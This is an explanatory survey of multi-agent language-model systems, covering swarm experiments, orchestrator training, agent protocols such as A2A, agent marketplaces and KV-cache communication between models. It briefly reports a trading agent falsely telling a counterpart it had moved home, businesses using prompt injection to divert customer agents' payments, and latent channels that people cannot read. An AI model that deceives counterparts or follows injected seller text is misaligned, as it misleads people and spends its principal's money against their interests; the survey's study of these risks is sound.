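For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. The team sorted the failures into 14 types. Problems with the system's design, such as agents that repeated steps or disobeyed the task description, made up 44.2% of failures. Another 32.3% were breakdowns between agents. In one, an agent discovered that a login needed a phone number as the username but never told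 its supervisor, and the supervisor kept sending the wrong details. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly.

Cemri and colleagues improved results by redesigning the systems without changing the model, so the model's weakness wasn't the only cause of the failures. But a lone agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, and the failure counts don't measure how many of these runs a lone agent would have completed. Groups whose agents belong to different owners have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists some that arise only with separate owners or private information, such as an agent never finding out that another one has the ability it needs.

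### A search for software flaws

Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. In the standard method, agents worked independently, each examining an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents received the same instructions and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine. These agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real.

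The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The swarm found 266, but it used 27 million tokens and searched more of the code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere.

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core directories | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
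| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

Counting only the core directories cuts the swarm's lead from a factor of three to about one and a half. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which is reasonable because "roughly half" is a rounded figure and 21 flaws are a small sample. The last row is somewhat unfair to the swarm, though, because it includes tokens the swarm used outside those directories.

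The test also changed two things at once. The swarm's agents could communicate, and they could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. They used this freedom to build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A third group, with the same freedom but no forum, would have shown how much the communication contributed.

Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Both methods probably missed many more. If the searches were independent and all flaws were equally easy to find, an overlap of 12 would imply about 230 flaws in the core directories (21 × 133 / 12). The two searches together found about 142. The true number could well be higher than 230, since both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws. Someone who wants to secure a program would do better to run both searches than to choose one.

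### Building a game together

The flaw hunters didn't depend on one another's work, since a flaw that one agent missed didn't spoil another's search. Software development is harder to divide, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic therefore had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser.

The agents worked in a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a set of proposed edits that somebody has to merge into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged, as well as code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents. A swarm could score well on the first measure if every agent worked alone, so the two measures are most informative together.

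Swarms of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated badly. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The share of changes they merged also fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents. The later models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared code and merged most of its work.

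All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and action too fast for a human player. Merging code is evidently a different skill from designing a fun game. Anthropic also tried assigning teams in advance and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. In this test, the choice of model affected coordination much more than how the agents were organised.

### Copies and mixtures

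The agents in these swarms were copies of one model, so they had the same training and similar habits. Only their instructions, tools and context could set them apart. In an early version of the game test, 30 copies started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose a ray tracer (a program for drawing realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they had learned.

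This similarity helps an orchestrator predict how a copy will read its instructions, and it lets any copy take over another's job. But a second copy is a poor reviewer if it has the same blind spot as the first, and a thousand copies can make the same mistake at once. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more because they will have different histories and not all of them will be Claude. Even so, it expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

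Using models from different developers should help, but their errors are also related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Models learn from much of the same public text, which may be part of the reason.

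A mixed team also needs models that are good enough. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others 65% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them is right 78.7% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone. In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues found this trade-off between variety and quality when they had a model combine several draft answers. On a common test of chat quality, drafts from the single best model gave better results than drafts from a mixture of models.

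Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of debating peers scored 2 points higher, a gain that Kim and colleagues mostly attribute to the stronger member. They also varied which of each company's models served as orchestrator and which as subagents, and found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. Anthropic's research system had used the opposite arrangement, a stronger orchestrator with weaker subagents. One benchmark can't settle which arrangement is better, but these results are a reason not to assume that the best model should be the orchestrator.

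Mixtures therefore seem most promising when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. The evidence that they help in agent work is still weak.

### Training agents to work together

Anthropic's 2025 research system relied on written instructions for dividing the work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would replace such instructions with training. It compared them to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people added to prompts until training made models reason without it. A trained model could decide how many subagents a job needs, even for jobs its developers never thought of.

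When several agents are trained together, it is hard to tell which ones deserve the reward. Some may have worked badly even if the final answer is correct, and most may have worked well even if it is wrong. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes avoiding this problem by training only the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and using fixed earlier versions of the model as subagents. Moonshot treated the subagents' reports as part of the environment, like the results of a tool call.

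The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measured how well the whole task went. Without the other two parts, the orchestrator tended to do everything with a single agent, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The first part therefore rewarded it for creating subagents. But it could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewarded subtasks that subagents finished. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only r_perf counted by the end.

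Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, measured in "critical steps". At each stage, it counted the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one step to combine their results. The run has 54 steps, but only 32 are critical. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents would reduce the critical steps to 17, while adding a fourth subagent with trivial work would not reduce them at all.

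On broad searches, the trained group was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses correct items or lists wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot's next version raised the limit on simultaneous subagents from 100 to 300 and the limit on tool calls per task from 1,500 to more than 4,000, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*.

Running more subagents at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on avoiding idle waiting and repeated work.

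It is hard to say how common such training is. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether they trained Codex and Claude Code to coordinate. None of the methods Zhang surveyed explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. An orchestrator that stops too late keeps running subagents after it has enough results, as Anthropic's early research agents did.

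### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a large group of agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, all powered by an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

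The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs. If each message went to a single agent, at most about one pair in 18 ever communicated.

OpenAI's staff steered the run, which combined several of the arrangements described above. They told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches, which helps to counter the tendency of copies of a model to work alike. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful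 ideas from each group and passed them on to others, including the group that succeeded.

Mathematics suits this approach because one correct proof is enough and failed attempts waste only computation. Even so, OpenAI executives put the cost of the computation in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run, and it reported no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that could not communicate, so it is unclear whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

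## Messages in words and the protocols that carry them

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem all belonged to OpenAI, whose staff could pass ideas between groups of agents. Agents with different owners usually have to share ideas through messages alone. For one agent's message to work on another, the delivery, format, meaning and authority all have to match.

Suppose an airline quotes €120 for a flight to Lisbon, and a traveller's agent asks the airline's agent to hold seat 14C.

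- Delivery: the request has to reach the airline's real agent, and take effect only once even if the traveller's agent repeats it.
- Format: both programs have to read the fields, such as the date of the flight, in the same way.
- Meaning: "hold" could mean 20 minutes while the customer pays, or until tomorrow night. It could fix the fare or only keep the seat, and at the end it could lapse or turn into a purchase.
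- Authority: the traveller must have allowed the agent to accept whatever the hold costs, and the airline must have allowed its agent to promise a fare.

Software often detects a failure of delivery or format, because no reply arrives or a field is invalid. A mismatch in meaning can go undetected until it costs somebody money. When the airline's agent replies "held", both agents record a successful exchange, but the traveller plans to pay in the morning, and by then the fare is €190.

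### Speech acts and hidden beliefs

Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they designed languages for communication between programs built by different teams. They borrowed the idea of a speech act from philosophy, meaning an action performed by saying something. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where the word "foul" changes the state of the game when the referee says it but not when a player does.

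KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, labelled each message with the act it performed, such as asking or telling. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, came from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. It had 22 acts, according to *The Civilization Framework* (2026), each with conditions for performing it and an intended effect. For a sender s, a receiver r and a statement φ, with B standing for "believes", the definition of "inform" was roughly:

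Condition: Bₛφ and not Bₛ(Bᵣφ or Bᵣ¬φ)

Intended effect: Bᵣφ

The sender must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The aim is for the receiver to believe it too.

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that no outsider can check such conditions. When the airline's agent informs the traveller's agent that the airline will keep 14C until 18:00, the airline's agent follows the standard only if it believes this. But programs have no agreed place for storing beliefs, and companies don't normally show one another their code. When an exchange went wrong, nobody could establish which side had broken the rules. The definitions also assumed that speakers were sincere, which is a poor assumption in buying and selling. They even ruled out some useful messages. For example, a buyer's agent couldn't close a negotiation by "informing" the seller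 of the agreed price, because the seller already knew it.

Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A common notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), so the airline's reply might create this commitment:

C(airline, traveller, €120 paid by 18:00, ticket for seat 14C)

If the traveller pays at 17:30, the airline owes a ticket. Issuing the ticket fulfils the commitment, and demanding €190 violates it. Anyone who has the messages and the payment record can check this without looking inside either program. The order of messages also matters less, since the traveller could pay before the written confirmation arrives, as long as both sides eventually keep their commitments.

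Designers still had to agree on what counted as a payment or a ticket. KQML had also split into dialects, and agents using different ones couldn't reliably interpret each other's messages. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate over semantics had crowded out other issues that developers needed to resolve before they could build robust systems.

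### What a shared natural language changes

Language models can communicate without a vocabulary their designers agreed in advance. An airline's model will recognise "could you keep 14C for me?" as a request to hold a seat even if nobody programmed that phrase. *G2CP* (2026) observes that agents built on language models typically use natural language instead of structured protocols. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that natural language can convey nuance and context that a formal agent language can't encode.

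Even in a shared language, though, "hold" can mean different things in different sales. US rules, for example, require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, if the flight is at least a week away. A model trained on a lot of American travel advice might assume a free 24-hour hold when the airline offers only the refund. A program from the 1990s would probably have returned an error for an undefined term, whereas a language model can assume a plausible meaning and continue.

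*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) makes a similar point with a message containing the task "book_flight" and the destination New York. Any program that follows the protocol can parse the message, but nothing ensures that both agents agree on what booking involves or what "New York" covers, such as whether it includes Newark airport in New Jersey.

Running the same model on both sides would make agreement more likely, but the two copies could agree on the wrong reading. The airline's conditions of sale determine what the traveller gets, so the agents have to consult them. Language models have an advantage because they can ask an unplanned question, such as whether the hold fixes the fare, but they don't always do so. Guessing instead of asking was one of the main causes of failure in OSWorld 2.0.

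Language models have therefore solved much of the vocabulary problem while making the remaining misunderstandings harder to notice. Some researchers are now reintroducing commitments, and *The Civilization Framework* lists several recent systems that do this for language-model agents, including one with typed certificates for commitments.

### Agent2Agent, step by step

The leading standard for messages between agents with different owners is Agent2Agent, or A2A. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives its main aim as letting agents work together without access to one another's internal state. The traveller's agent never sees the airline's model, tools or memory. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains the parts of the current version, which would handle the seat like this:

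1. The airline publishes an agent card, a file that describes its agent's skills, the connection types it supports and how callers must log in.
2. The traveller's agent discovers the card at a fixed path on the airline's web domain. (It could also get the card from a catalogue or from its own settings.) It chooses the first connection type on the card's list that it can use.
3. It sends a message asking for the hold. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw data, a link or structured fields.
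4. The airline's agent can answer a simple question directly. For the hold, it opens a task with its own identifier, which starts as "submitted" and moves to "working".
5. If the airline's agent needs the passenger's name, it changes the task's state to "input required". If it needs permission or a credential, it uses "authorisation required".
6. The airline's agent returns an artifact, the product of the task, which here is a confirmation of the hold. It then marks the task "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

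The traveller's agent can follow the task by asking for its status repeatedly, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the airline's agent an address to notify. Notifications may arrive twice, so the receiving program has to recognise duplicates. By default, the call that sends a message waits until the task ends or needs something from the caller. This works for a task that takes five seconds, but one that takes twenty minutes may run into a time limit.

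These rules cover most of delivery and format but much less of meaning, because a skill on an agent card is only a name with a description, tags and examples. Ghumare points out that a model or the developer's own table still has to match a job to an agent. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with a "common semantic model", but in the same announcement the Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls it "the syntactic layer" and says there is still an opportunity to build richer semantics. Muscariello's description fits the seat example better, since an agent could follow every A2A rule and still misunderstand "hold".

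A2A only partly establishes whether an agent has the authority to act. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that Cisco started, explains that the specification requires an authorisation check on every operation. A card can also list the permissions that each skill needs. These checks control what the caller may do in the airline's system, but they don't show that the traveller agreed to a €15 fee. The "authorisation required" state lets an agent pass the request back along a chain until it reaches a person. The state grants no permission by itself, and Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel so that the agents along the chain can't read them. For payments, Google and its partners developed a companion protocol, AP2, in which signed "mandates" provide evidence of the user's consent.

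Version 1.0 also specifies how to sign an agent card and check the signature. The airline signs a standardised form of the card with a private key, and the traveller's agent checks it with the matching public key. If an attacker copies the card and changes only the address, the check fails. But the attacker could write a new card and sign it with a different key. As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that the card is unaltered, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation's announcement therefore goes too far in describing signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification".

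Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation in June, when more than 100 companies supported it (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the move could make it easier for businesses to combine agents and tools from different providers.

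The adoption figures for A2A come from the project itself. The Linux Foundation reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gave the same figure in August. According to the August announcement, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to such assistants. Support can range from a public endorsement to daily use, and neither announcement gives the number of tasks that agents complete over A2A.

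### Efficiency, versatility and portability

Every way of writing messages involves a compromise between versatility, efficiency and portability, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) call the Agent Communication Trilemma in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. A versatile protocol supports many kinds of message, an efficient one costs little to run, and a portable one takes little human work to adopt. A fixed format for bank data is easy to adopt, but agents can use it only for messages about banking. Formal vocabularies can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build each one into their agents. Natural language is versatile and needs little programming, but it requires running a costly model for every message, and its ambiguity causes errors.

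Marro and colleagues support the trilemma with examples but don't prove that the three goals must conflict. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) nonetheless calls the goals "inherently incompatible" when it restates the trilemma. Cheaper models would ease the conflict, though for a task as simple as reading a date, a few lines of ordinary code will probably still cost less than a model.

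Agora, a protocol by Marro and colleagues, lets agents change methods according to how often they need to communicate. They use natural language for rare requests and existing standards for very common ones. For requests that fall between these, they can negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages they will exchange, and each can write a short program to handle its side. They identify the document by its hash, a code calculated from the text, so both can confirm they have the same version.

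In one demonstration, a tour company's agent repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and a reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating this format and writing the programs for it cost $0.043, while each exchange in natural language cost an average of $0.020, so the protocol recovered its cost on the third request.

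In a second demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and food delivery. The requests cost $7.67 in total with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. The researchers set up the links between agents by hand, so the agents didn't have to find one another. The lower cost doesn't show that the agents understood one another better.

A protocol document could define how long a hold on the seat lasts and whether it fixes the fare. Even then, two agents can read the same text differently. If the document gives the expiry time as 18:00 without a time zone, a program using Madrid time will release the seat an hour before the hold expires for a program using Lisbon time. Once running, the programs will repeat this mistake on every booking, and no model will be reading the messages to notice it.

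### Agents that trade for different people

Researchers have also tested agents that each have a different principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained in the company's chat program without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

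Delivering and formatting messages was easy because all the agents were Claude models writing in the same channel. The employees had also given their agents authority to trade. Even so, one agent, which had no way to check with its employee first, bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. Another agent, discussing a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed its slow reply on having moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person online. Under FIPA's rules this message would have been an improper "inform", but the other agent had no way to detect that.

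Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted for real. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

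People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. They had seen the results of all four runs but didn't know which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

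The employees were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some of the sellers did cheat. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among as many as 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The agents could search, send text, make a structured offer and pay. A customer's benefit was:

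Benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value was twice the average price of the items. For a meal that normally costs $20 and is bought at that price, the benefit is $20 if it meets every requirement, but −$20 if the restaurant lacks the live music the customer asked for.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with longer lists of ordinary search results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

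The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The mildest case falls below that range, since GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a factor of 4.5. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer search results led to more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accepted. A business in such a market could gain more from replying quickly than from improving its service or cutting its prices.

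Some businesses made false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews or warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, adding text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. These are 2025 models, so the exact results are out of date.

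Developers could reduce the first-offer bias by having the harness block payment until several offers have arrived or a set time has passed. False claims are harder to deal with, because the customer's agent would need evidence from a source other than the seller. Current protocols help with neither problem. An agent can use A2A correctly, reach the intended business, and still accept a bad price. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that signed cards address impersonation, but identifies no earlier work that checks whether negotiations carried over A2A or MCP are strategically sound.

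## Communication through internal states instead of words

When agents communicate over a protocol such as A2A, the sending model turns its internal state into words, one token at a time, and the receiving model turns those words back into an internal state of its own. In latent communication, one model instead passes some of its internal numbers, usually its KV cache, directly to another. In experiments this has been faster than text and often more accurate, but people can't read what passes between the models. Latent communication is still a research method. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed groups of agents as coordinating exclusively in natural language.

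### What the KV cache stores

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through the layers. In every layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three shorter lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of the newest token and the key of an earlier one determine how much the newest token draws on the earlier one, and the earlier token's value is what it draws. In symbols:

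Output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the newest token's query, K and V are the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", some layer might give "trophy" a high weight when processing "it".

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Providers also use this cache to avoid repeated work when a coding agent's harness resends an unchanged history. A model can compute the cache for a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to write an answer one token at a time, which is much slower. When models communicate by text, the sender has to write the message this way, and the receiver then has to process it from scratch.

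### The size of the channel

A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens picks one at each step, so a token can carry at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of latent communication, Liu (2026) points out that the chosen token leaves out the alternatives and the probability the model assigned to each.

The cache entry for the same token is far larger. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers. Each stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each of these has 128 numbers, according to the configuration that Khare gives in *Think Before You Speak* (2026). One token's entry therefore holds:

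2 × 28 × 8 × 128 = 57,344 numbers

At the usual 16 bits per number, that is 917,504 bits, about 53,000 times as many as the token can carry.

This ratio compares only storage size. The model computes its cache from the text by a fixed rule, so the cache of a 100-token question can't contain more information about the question than the text does, which is at most 1,720 bits. Anyone with the question and the same model can recompute the cache exactly. A cache can still be useful to a different model because it contains the results of the sender's computation, which draws on what the sender learned in training.

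*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the sender's cache a receiver needs. The sender and receiver were both copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache divides into 288 groups. When the receiver could also read the question, blanking out all but 10 groups lowered its accuracy on school maths problems only from 91.7% to 88.3%, presumably because it could solve many of them without the cache. When it couldn't read the question, it did badly even with 150 groups and needed more to recover.

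### How Cache-to-Cache works

The best-known method for passing caches between different models comes from *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first ran an "oracle" experiment to test whether a better cache could improve answers without adding tokens. A small Qwen3 model answered 58.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly without examples, and 63.4% when worked examples came before each question. In a third run, the model read the examples and the question, and then the researchers deleted the examples' part of the cache. The remaining cache was as long as the one without examples, but the model got 62.3% right. Reading the examples had changed the keys and values of the question, which accounted for about four fifths of the benefit.

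That experiment used one model at a time. Two different models store different numbers for the same text, and they may also split it into different tokens and have different numbers of layers. In Cache-to-Cache, the "sharer" supplies a cache and the "receiver" answers. Both read the same question, and then:

1. Software matches their tokens. It turns each receiver token back into text and splits that text with the sharer's vocabulary. If one receiver token becomes several sharer tokens, it uses the longest.
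2. It matches their layers from the end, pairing the last with the last and the second-to-last with the second-to-last, until the model with fewer layers runs out.
3. For each pair of layers, a small neural network called a fuser takes in both caches and computes a correction to the receiver's.
4. The software adds the correction, and the receiver writes its answer from the fused cache.

With R for the receiver's cache, S for the sharer's and m for the sharer layer that matches receiver layer n, the fused cache is:

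Fusedₙ = Rₙ + gₙ × Fₙ(Rₙ, Sₘ)

The gate gₙ is 1 if the layer uses the correction and 0 if it keeps its own cache. Fu and colleagues added gates because layers responded differently in the oracle experiment. Enriching a single layer lowered accuracy for 26 of the 28 layers, although enriching all of them together helped.

Training adjusts only the fusers and gates, leaving both language models frozen. The receiver is given a question from a set of 500,000 example conversations, and training makes it more likely to predict the example answer from the fused cache. The gates start with values between 0 and 1, which can be changed gradually, and training pushes them towards fully on or fully off.

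Adding the correction to the receiver's cache works better than replacing the cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translated one, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to 44.9% when they added the correction instead, and to 48.0% when they also used the gates.

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, investigated why replacing a model's cache fails. They asked a small Qwen model about a passage with the answer blanked out, while a sender had read the full passage. The model answered 18.0% of the questions without help and 66.5% when it read the full passage itself. With the best of eight methods for replacing its cache with one built from the sender's side, it answered 20.0%. When the model kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's, it answered 55.5% without any training and 69.5% after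 a small adjustment.

They attribute this to keys competing for weight in attention, so that a tiny error can shift the weight to the wrong token. Random noise that left the cache 99.5% similar to the original, by a standard measure, cut accuracy to 0.5%. A genuine cache of the full passage was very slightly less similar but gave 44.5% accuracy. A translated cache can therefore be useless even if it looks almost right. Adding a cache worked in a test where the sender and receiver were the same model, so that result doesn't show that different models can share caches as easily.

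### What the accuracy gains mean

Fu and colleagues report that Cache-to-Cache is 6.4 to 14.2 points more accurate on average than individual models, and 3.1 to 5.4 points more accurate than communication by text. The first range matches the gains over two of the three sharers. The gains over the receiver alone were 9.6 to 11.9 points. The table shows their average results on the four tests with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

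| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after further training, no sharer | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

Using a copy of the receiver as the sharer adds no new knowledge, yet it produced 9.5 points of the 11-point gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the trained fusers and the extra computation, and only about 1.5 points from the other model's knowledge. The fusers are also large, with 478 million adjustable values compared with 596 million in the whole receiver.

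The setup of the comparison with text gives the cache an advantage. The sharer was told to write one sentence of background knowledge and not to give the answer, while the fusers had no such restriction and had been trained for the job.

The speed advantage is easier to accept. In one timing test, the exchange took 445 milliseconds with caches and 1,596 with text. Writing the 80-token message alone took 1,312 milliseconds, whereas fusing the caches took 90. But letting the model that shares its cache answer directly can be better. Qwen3-4B answered 87.5% of a set of science questions correctly, taking 0.24 seconds per question. Qwen3-0.6B, using Qwen3-4B's cache, answered 60.2% correctly at 0.27 seconds per question, and a more complex fuser raised its accuracy to 81.0%.

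The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the main tests were multiple-choice questions with answers of up to 64 tokens. Fu and colleagues also tested longer documents, and with Qwen3-4B as the sharer, the advantage over text shrank to 0.4 points on those of more than 8,000 tokens. None of these tests closely resembles a coding agent handing over an unfinished task.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of a message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this in LatentMAS, a system in which copies of a model pass on their caches, including those of "latent thoughts" that the model never writes as text. On competition mathematics, the messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. When Zhang and Emu replaced each message with one about a different question, 8.3 of those points remained. The other 6.7 points depended on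 the right message, but with only 60 questions, the true figure could be between about 0.4 and 12.5.

Some transfers of internal states carry specific content. *LatentPort* (2026) passed a 4-billion-parameter model's internal memory of a document to a 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model assigned the actual next token about 2.6 times as much probability with the correct memory as with a mismatched one.

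### Attempts to avoid an adapter for every pair

Cache-to-Cache needs a separate adapter (the fusers and gates) for each pair of sharer and receiver, so ten models that all share with one another would need 90. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each model two adapters, one that translates its cache into a shared format and one that translates back. Ten models then need 20 adapters, and an eleventh adds only two. This worked between models that differed in size, random starting values or training language. For example, a Russian model could continue from the translated cache of a Spanish one. But the models had only 100 to 400 million parameters, and the main test was how well they predicted the rest of a text.

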